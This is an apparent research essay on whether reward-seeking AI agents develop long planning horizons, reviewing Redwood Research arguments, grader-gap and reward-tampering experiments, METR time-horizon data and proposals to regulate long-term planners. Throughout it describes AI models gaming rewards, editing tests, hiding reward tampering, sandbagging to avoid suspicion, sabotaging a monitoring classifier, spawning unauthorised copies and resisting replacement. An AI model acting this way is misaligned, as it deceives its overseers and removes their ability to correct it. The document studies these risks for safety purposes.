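A reward-seeker wants a high score, but once training stops and the agent is in ordinary use, there may not be one. The agent might have strong evidence of this, for instance if it knows that its developers don't train on the sessions it is working in. Redwood Research thinks the agent's behaviour would then be hard to predict.

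The agent could keep acting as if it were in training. If it values only reward and sees a 1 per cent chance that somebody will score the session, its choices matter to it only in that 1 per cent of cases, so it behaves as before.

An agent with mixed motives might not keep a short horizon. Suppose it gives reward a weight of 1 and some other aim, such as completing grand projects, a weight of 0.02. When a score is certain, reward outweighs the other aim by 50 to 1. When the chance of a score is 1 per cent, reward counts for only 0.01, and the other aim outweighs it by two to one. A motive too weak to notice in training could therefore come to dominate the agent's behaviour in use, even if neither weight changes.

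The agent might also reflect on what it wants. Redwood Research points out that an intelligent agent would see how much this matters, since its goal largely determines what it brings about. It might decide that "reward" means doing the job well, or settle on a goal with no time limit.

Reflection seems more dangerous where nobody is watching. A short-sighted agent might start an unauthorised copy of itself on the company's computers, perhaps just to explore without a monitor. Redwood Research worries that the copy, having already broken the rules, would see continuing the cover-up as the obvious choice, because otherwise people will find out while they can still correct it. This is less convincing for an agent that values nothing after the episode, because later discovery doesn't matter to it. Starting the copy might not help the original agent either. If the copy wants reward and believes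 that nobody will monitor or train it, it has no clear reason to do what the original wants.

### Training that continues on the job

Developers could give reward a clear meaning again by training the agent on its real work. They have a commercial reason to do so, since an agent that only makes its work look good isn't much use. Continued training limits how far an agent's behaviour can drift, because its actions still have to score well. But it wouldn't necessarily remove a patient motive, since an agent could score well almost all the time and undermine its overseers only rarely.

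An agent's episode can also become longer. The parts of a real project depend on one another, so developers may want to score each action by its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment. Redwood Research suggests that an agent trained on such scores might treat the entire deployment as its episode. It would then have months to take over, and its copies would have a reason to work together.

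An agent that maintains the company's code might also maintain the training software, and could then subtly alter its own updates to reinforce its present habits. An agent also learns from real work which tricks go unnoticed, and catching some of them in training may only make the rest subtler.

### Removing the visible cases

Short-sighted agents tend to reveal themselves early, but penalising them may only make them more careful, as it did with Alex in Cotra's scenario. An assistant that learns to edit its test file only when nobody is likely to check has to take into account next week's review as well as today's score. If developers keep penalising whatever they catch, the motives that survive may have increasingly long horizons, an effect Redwood Research calls a "ratchet".

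The earlier example of honest tests showed that a single round can favour models that guard their goals, and repetition makes the effect much stronger. Suppose 95 per cent of a developer's misaligned candidate models are short-sighted and 5 per cent are patient. Each inspection rejects half of the short-sighted models and a twentieth of the patient ones. Patient models make up 9 per cent of those remaining after one inspection and 57 per cent after five, by which point 93 per cent of all candidates have been rejected. The shift would be smaller if short-sighted models that passed one inspection were also more likely to pass the next.

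The survivors don't need grand ambitions. Redwood Research describes a "deployment influence-seeker", an AI that wants to be the one doing the work. It has to keep looking good for as long as developers might withdraw or retrain it, so its horizon extends well beyond one task. It may also hide other copies' misbehaviour, because a scandal could get it replaced.

Developers could use what they catch as evidence for slowing down or for more expensive safety work, instead of only training it away. They could also try inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that it may exploit flaws in the scoring, so that exploiting them doesn't teach it to disobey. Redwood Research finds this promising, but warns that it also strongly draws the model's attention to the idea of protecting its motives from training. Inoculation prompting could therefore prevent reward-seeking but encourage goal-guarding.

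### Does ability bring long-term goals with it?

Each of these mechanisms needs a particular event to lengthen the horizon, but some people argue that general ability is enough. A short-sighted agent has to think about rocks in the same way as a far-sighted one, because rocks behave the same for both. Making plans and getting round obstacles work much the same over an hour as over a decade. On this view, nobody knows how to teach an agent to think well about the distant future without also making the agent, or at least some part of it, care about that future.

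The usual reply relies on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an agent's intelligence does little to restrict its goals. For example, an agent could prefer one paperclip now to a hundred in a minute. It could still predict the steel market ten years ahead, but it would have no use for the prediction.

People who expect more capable agents to develop long-term goals can accept that a capable myopic agent is possible. They claim that training is very unlikely to produce one, because developers choose what to reward but can't directly choose what the agent wants. They add that a truly myopic agent would have no reason to gather power for later use. Reliably producing one must therefore be at least as hard as reliably producing an agent that lacks this reason, which makes myopia look much less like a shortcut.

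A rational agent need not discount the future at a rate that matches the world, such as the rate at which paperclips rust. Rust determines how many paperclips will be left next year, but the agent may not care about next year's paperclips at all.

The orthogonality thesis establishes that an able agent with a short horizon could exist, but it doesn't provide a way to train one. BoMAI, the boxed agent, is a theoretical example of such an agent, but its designers write its objective into the program, whereas a language model has to learn its objective from training.

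The opposing argument is also incomplete, because even if concern for the future tends to develop alongside planning skill, training can penalise that concern whenever it reduces the agent's reward. Greater ability therefore seems most likely to lengthen the horizon after training has stopped, or when the agent is capable enough to hide this concern.

### Tasks that take a week

AI agents are taking on longer jobs. METR published its latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued for another year, it would grow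 from 40 hours to about 400.

Progress has been faster than some close observers expected. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her central forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, though the 95 per cent confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours.

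The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92. The same proportional increase may also be harder to achieve at some horizons than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated from 228 tasks and 26 AIs that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

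Everyday work is also messier than a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts those internal figures at about 16 and 9 minutes, which would make the estimates roughly nine and six hours. These figures aren't directly comparable with the headline results, which use a 50 per cent success rate.

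These figures show why developers might want longer episodes, though they don't measure how far ahead an AI's concerns reach. If an agent can do a week's work, developers have reason to give it week-long tasks, and training it on the final result means letting that result affect the reward for its first action.

The gaps in ability create a similar pressure. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. To improve such judgement, developers can delay the reward longer or reward a forecast of distant success. Both could teach an agent to value more distant outcomes.

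### Small jobs, readable memory and repeated audits

The simplest way to keep an agent's opportunities small is to keep its tasks small, which Redwood Research recommends despite the loss of coordination. But METR tries to choose tasks that don't divide easily. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals another fault. Splitting tasks up is therefore likely to hurt performance most on the longer tasks that AI is learning to do.

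*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a forum post on designing short-sighted agents, notes that a fixed planning horizon should help but that nobody knows how to choose its length.

Small tasks also help less if the sessions share a memory. Redwood Research would limit channels that people can't read, such as memory banks that store information as long lists of numbers. It would use monitors that keep no memory between checks, and would rephrase some of their input so that hidden signals are less likely to survive. It would also stop agents from moving between systems or starting unauthorised copies.

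These limits don't have to block every message. In the earlier illustration, each affected session converted 1.2 others on average, so the goal kept spreading. If the limits reduce this to 0.9, the spread from a single case dies out after an average of ten affected sessions. The limits also make the agent less useful, because an assistant that forgets everything overnight has to work it out again the next morning.

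Audits during deployment can catch what the limits miss. An audit before release also gives some reassurance: if it is thorough and realistic and finds nothing like an ambitious goal, such a goal is less likely to appear later. Redwood Research calls this reasoning fragile because one case might be enough. It criticises Anthropic's pilot risk report for leaving out misalignment that spreads during deployment, but says a later report on Mythos and Opus 4.7 discussed it reasonably.

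Random checks will probably miss the first case, but they have a good chance of finding a goal that has started to spread. Once it has reached one session in a thousand, a random sample of 3,000 sessions has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected session. The auditors would still have to recognise it, and they would need to examine agents with their accumulated notes, since a fresh copy with an empty memory might behave perfectly.

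How developers respond to a failed audit matters as much as the audit itself. If they only retrain the model until it passes, each repeated audit adds another round of selection for patient motives. Tracing the goal to a particular note, deleting that note and closing the channel would remove the cause without rewarding better concealment.

Redwood Research also proposes a new safety test. In tests of security measures, a team usually plays a hostile AI and controls everything the AI does. In the new test, the team would control only a small, perhaps random, fraction of the AI's actions and try to cause a failure elsewhere. This would measure whether one bad session can corrupt others. A more basic protection would be to give the model a stable character, with firm principles against acquiring a desire for power.

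### Regulating the planning horizon

In a 2024 article in Science, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell propose a law barring developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time. They also propose strict controls on the resources needed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and mandatory reporting.

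Cohen accepted in a 2024 podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy that a ban would prohibit some harmless systems. He argues for one because developers can't safely test an agent by giving it a real opportunity to seize control. They could stage a fake opportunity, but an agent that recognized it as fake would have a reason to behave well until its release. Developers would then learn very little about that agent from years of good results with less capable ones.

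Cohen suggested deciding which agents are too capable by listing the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimating the resources and training required to produce them. Computing power could serve as a rough proxy. Systems below some limit would be exempt, as would pure imitators of human behaviour, which he doesn't expect to use their abilities for radically superhuman ends. In 2024 he described language models as a hybrid of imitation and fairly weak reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has since driven much of their progress in coding and mathematics, so the exemption for imitators would probably cover few leading models now.

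Cohen thought such a law might not be politically feasible right away. As interim steps, he mentioned export controls on hardware and more openness about companies' safety tests. He was also frustrated with the academic response. He said many researchers decline to assess the argument because they consider it speculation, or say another risk worries them more without explaining why this one shouldn't.

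The article has had some influence on research, with 32 citations in Scopus. The main bill under discussion at the time of the interview was California's SB 1047, which concerned AI that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Cohen said the bill wasn't really about loss of control at all. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it later that month.

The definition could also miss myopic agents that acquire long-term goals, because it covers algorithms *designed* to prefer plans that work over a long time. An agent trained on two-hour episodes could pick up a ten-year goal from a shared notes file, even though nobody designed it to plan that far ahead. A regulator who looked only at the training method would probably approve it.

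A 2025 proposal, *Position*, would instead regulate agents by the length of the action sequences they carry out on their own. This standard is based on what an agent does in use, so it could cover an agent whose goals had changed since training. But a regulator would have to decide where a sequence ends. Five hundred two-hour sessions linked by notes could look like five hundred short sequences, even if together they carry out a single plan lasting several months.

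## What do experiments on language models show about the reach of reward-seeking?

Arguments about training don't settle how far a real model's interest in reward extends. An experiment can test whether a model follows its grader at all, whether it tampers with its reward within an episode, or whether it gives up reward in one episode to gain more in another. Only the third kind of test measures the model's horizon, but researchers have mostly run the first two.

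### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that does good work to help its user and one that does good work to please its grader behave alike as long as the user and the grader want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to tell them apart by changing what a model believes the grader rewards. They did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, because capable models often recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that.

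Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of news articles, memos and academic papers set in a world where some false claim is true, and further training on them leads the target model to treat the claim as true. The roughly 4,600 documents for each claim described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on that information, so the target model had no behaviour to copy.

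Early attempts with one claim at a time failed. A model that learned that EU law required a certain style of code concluded that OpenAI's leaders must want it too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite pairs of claims. For example, one copy learned that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leaders want double ones, and the other learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is then

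grader gap = rate of single quotes when the grader wants them − rate when the leaders want them

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader over the other authority. The researchers measured this gap in four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from early to late in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They tested three harmless coding habits and set four authorities against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law. For each version of o3, they fine-tuned 36 models.

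Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest versions, whichever authority the grader conflicted with. When two other authorities conflicted, the gap between them changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on short Python problems, but the results were mixed on more realistic programming exercises.

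The earlier promise-breaking figures come from a task in which the model needs an editing tool to finish its work, but can get access to the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The grader gap in this task was 78 percentage points for the late version and 16 for the early one. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. It mostly identified that authority, but a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding habit, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

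This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, although it comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. It doesn't measure the model's horizon. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of text mentions a grader that rewards even ones. A late version of o3 answered 4. A model would do that if it wanted a high score only for this answer, if it wanted high scores for all its copies, or if it was pleasing the grader to keep training from changing some long-term goal.

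The experiments changed the model's beliefs about what earns reward, but not about when the reward arrives or which copy receives it, so they can't separate these motives.

### Tampering inside one episode

In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues tested whether minor gaming of rewards could lead to tampering. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from flattering users' political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the model access to a copy of its own training code, including the part that set its reward.

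The model had never trained on this last task, but it edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14 per cent). In seven of those, it also tried to hide the edit. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials, so its true tampering rate is very probably below 3 in 100,000. Training the first model not to flatter users made tampering much rarer but did not eliminate it.

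Denison and colleagues made it unusually easy for the model to discover that it could tamper with its reward. They deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and gave it a private space to plan in. Anthropic therefore made no claim about how often the models then in use would tamper in realistic conditions.

The experiment tests tampering within an episode, and a model with almost any planning horizon could have produced the result, whether it cared only about the current task or about all future ones. An edited reward function raises the score for the current task and may keep raising scores in later ones. Hiding the edit could prevent a penalty today or a correction next month.

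Later evidence suggests that models no longer need such an elaborate set-up to interfere with tests. Redwood Research's two cheating models received reward for passing unit tests, with no check on how they passed, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of samples on some tests. Reading a grading program is a useful first step towards tampering, though it isn't tampering itself.

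They cite two other cases from 2026. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

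In the Mythos case, the model gave up part of its score to avoid attention. This might have been long-term planning, but a model that valued only the current task would have reason to do the same if it expected the check to affect its score on that task. To tell which it was, we would need to know when the model thought somebody would check, and its remark doesn't show that.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* describes a simpler test in which a model wrote an answer and then graded it. In one condition, the grade became the model's reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of quality. The experiment used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on arithmetic, film reviews and news summaries.

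When Llama graded its own summaries and the grade set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while the measured quality stayed at about 0.05. Quality was about 0.20 when an outside grader set the reward. Llama's self-grades exceeded quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. More than half of the inflation therefore appeared even when the grades didn't affect the reward, and that part looks like ordinary overconfidence.

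This kind of tampering has the shortest possible horizon, because writing a high grade takes no preparation and is rewarded immediately. The discount factor therefore makes no difference, as with Nayebi's rewiring action. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* proves this for cases where honest work always receives less than full marks. It also suggests that a more capable model might inflate its grades to influence whether developers deploy it. The experiment did not test this possibility, which involves a longer horizon.

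Çağatan and Zhao's simulated grid worlds, which include the boat race mentioned earlier, also stay within single episodes of at most 50 steps. Each world has a recorded reward and a hidden score that measures how well the agent did what the designers wanted. In one task, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can make dry plants look watered. GPT-5-mini earned 13.26 in recorded reward on this task but only 3.41 on the hidden score. Reinforcement learning on smaller models widened such gaps, because the models settled on strategies that earned quick reward before they had found safer ones.

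A gap between the two scores doesn't show that a model is seeking reward. The prompts did not explain the goal or how the reward worked, so some models may have misunderstood the task. In another grid, every model took a prohibited shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present. A model that was tracking its supervisor should have behaved differently when the supervisor was absent.

Good behaviour can mislead in the same way. A version of Qwen3 scored very well on a test of whether agents resist being switched off, but Çağatan and Zhao found that it had misidentified the switch-off square as an object to collect. It walked straight onto the square and treated the end of the episode as a sign that it had picked up the object.

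### Evidence about other episodes

The finding most relevant to planning horizons comes from *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a 2026 study by Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and Hubinger. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) reports that the study found large differences between ordinary models and deliberately misaligned ones, but no evidence of general self-preservation or of reward-seeking beyond the episode.

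If this summary is right, a model can seek reward strongly enough to be misaligned without showing any concern for its other copies. This fits the view that training often produces on-episode reward-seekers. But Ozer and colleagues report the finding in half a sentence and don't describe the set-up or give the number of trials, so it is only modest evidence.

A negative result can also have several causes. The model may value only the current episode, it may never have had a believable chance to gain reward in another one, or it may have cared about other episodes and hidden this to protect its goals. A small test can also easily miss rare behaviour.

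One transcript, however, suggests that reward-seeking can reach beyond the current episode. Researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in its rewards, then asked it to write the instructions for a classifier, a program that would detect reward hacking and other worrying reasoning. The model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier without making this obvious. Nobody was going to apply the classifier to that episode, so weakening it could only help the model, or others like it, avoid detection later.

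This is weak evidence that models seek reward beyond the current episode. It is a single transcript from a model built to exhibit reward hacking, although the training used environments from real development. The model might have wanted future copies to earn more reward, but it might also have been hostile to monitoring in general or playing the part of an AI that cheats. Or it might have wrongly believed that the classifier would judge the session it was in.

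Sabotage of safety research can also be part of a wider change in a model's character. Ozer and colleagues cite Anthropic's *From shortcuts to sabotage* (2025), which found that learning to exploit rewards on coding tasks went together with broader misalignment. In one evaluation based on safety research, the model attempted sabotage 12 per cent of the time. That is often enough to take seriously, but it doesn't show whose reward, if anybody's, the model was trying to raise.

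The transcript and the negative result are compatible, because a model could occasionally act for the benefit of later episodes without having a stable goal of doing so, and different training could produce different planning horizons. Researchers could test which motive led to the sabotage in the transcript by changing who benefits from a weak classifier and checking whether the sabotage stops.

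### Patience with money

Another group of experiments measures time preference directly, by asking models to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums up to five years later closely fit a hyperbolic curve. Under this kind of discounting, an amount A after a delay D has a present value of

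A / (1 + kD)

A larger k means less patience. Value falls quickly at first and then more slowly, whereas the discount factor γ used earlier removes the same fraction at every step. People's choices also tend to follow a hyperbolic curve, and larger models fit it more closely. But the main analysis left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve, so it may overstate how consistent models are in general.

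Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that the models they measured discounted money three to eight times less steeply than people. They put the discount rate k, with delay measured in days, below 0.005 for the models and at about 0.013 for people. At these rates, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 today to a person and about $71 to a model with a k of 0.004.

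This apparent patience was unstable. Reasoning step by step made a smaller model less patient and a larger one more patient. In another test, 30 models were given a deadline and a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B still chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options. Only leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered correctly at least 95 per cent of the time.

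Other studies found even less consistency. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and told them to focus on either the future or the present. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini shifted strongly in the instructed direction. GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future, and two models gave the same answer every time. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, did not discount delayed money consistently.

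None of these studies tests reward-seeking, tampering or concern for reward beyond the episode. The model never receives the money it chooses. If it is in training, its reward depends on how the grader scores its answer, and that reward arrives at the same time whichever sum it picks. A model that cared only about its score on the current question could therefore give very patient financial advice. An impatient answer would be equally uninformative, since the model might be imitating an impatient person.

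The work on models' internal activity may be more useful. Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced Qwen3-4B's preference between short-term and long-term options to a group of middle and later layers. Adding a signal to one of those layers raised the likelihood of the long-term option relative to the short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. Researchers could look for similar activity when a model makes a choice that affects its own later reward. They would first have to show that the model treats reward and money alike, which these experiments don't establish.

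### What a decisive test would have to vary

A test of the model's horizon would keep the grader's wishes fixed and vary where and when the reward arrives. It must give the model a real trade-off between its current reward and reward in other episodes, as in the earlier button example and the experiments on hidden incentives. If the model gives up at most 0.2 of its own reward to gain 2 for its copies, it weights their reward at one tenth of its own. Repeating the test with gains that arrive an hour, a week or a year later would show how this weight falls with delay, giving a discount curve for reward.

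The test would also have to vary who benefits and whether training will follow. Suppose an action reduces the model's reward by 0.2 in the current episode. The table shows what we would expect four simplified kinds of model to choose.

| What the model believes | Wants reward only in this episode | Wants reward for all its copies | Wants reward for all its copies and guards that goal | Likes to help any AI |
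|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its copies gain 2, and developers will train on this episode | Declines | Acts | Declines | Acts |
| Its copies gain 2, and developers will score this episode but not train on it | Declines | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| An unrelated model gains 2, and developers will score this episode but not train on it | Declines | Declines | Declines | Acts |

The second row distinguishes a model that guards its goal against change from one that values only the current episode, and the third distinguishes concern about reward from general helpfulness. The second row has a weakness. A model that values only the number used in training has no reward at stake once training stops, so its choice in that row would reveal little about its horizon. The test therefore also needs a condition in which developers will train on the episode but the model has good reason to think that its goals will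 survive.

If the experimenters put the rules in a prompt, a model might realize that they are testing whether it cares about other copies' reward. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could measure other dispositions, and it seems well suited to measuring this concern. One copy of a model would learn that action A raises other copies' reward and action B lowers it, and a second copy would learn the reverse. If A and B earned the same reward in the current episode, even a slight concern for other copies should produce a difference between the two copies' choices.

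The o3 experiments suggested that models recall instilled beliefs less reliably in complex tasks, where a long horizon matters most. More capable models may also notice that their beliefs have been altered. Researchers would therefore need to try the test first on models trained to have a known horizon. They would also need enough trials. If concern for other episodes affects 1 per cent of choices, they would have to observe about 300 choices to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

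To learn about the motive to disempower overseers, researchers would also have to vary when people can correct a tampered reward. Suppose an episode lasts eight hours, and the model can give up some of its reward to lock the record of its score. In one condition an overseer will restore the true score after an hour, and in another she will do so the next day, after the episode has ended. A model that values only the reward it receives during the episode should give up reward for the lock only in the first condition.

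A model that gives something up for the lock in both conditions might care about other episodes, or it might care about the current episode's final record, like the boxed agent that treats its memory cell as its reward. Another condition, in which the lock protects only the scores of other episodes, could distinguish these motives.
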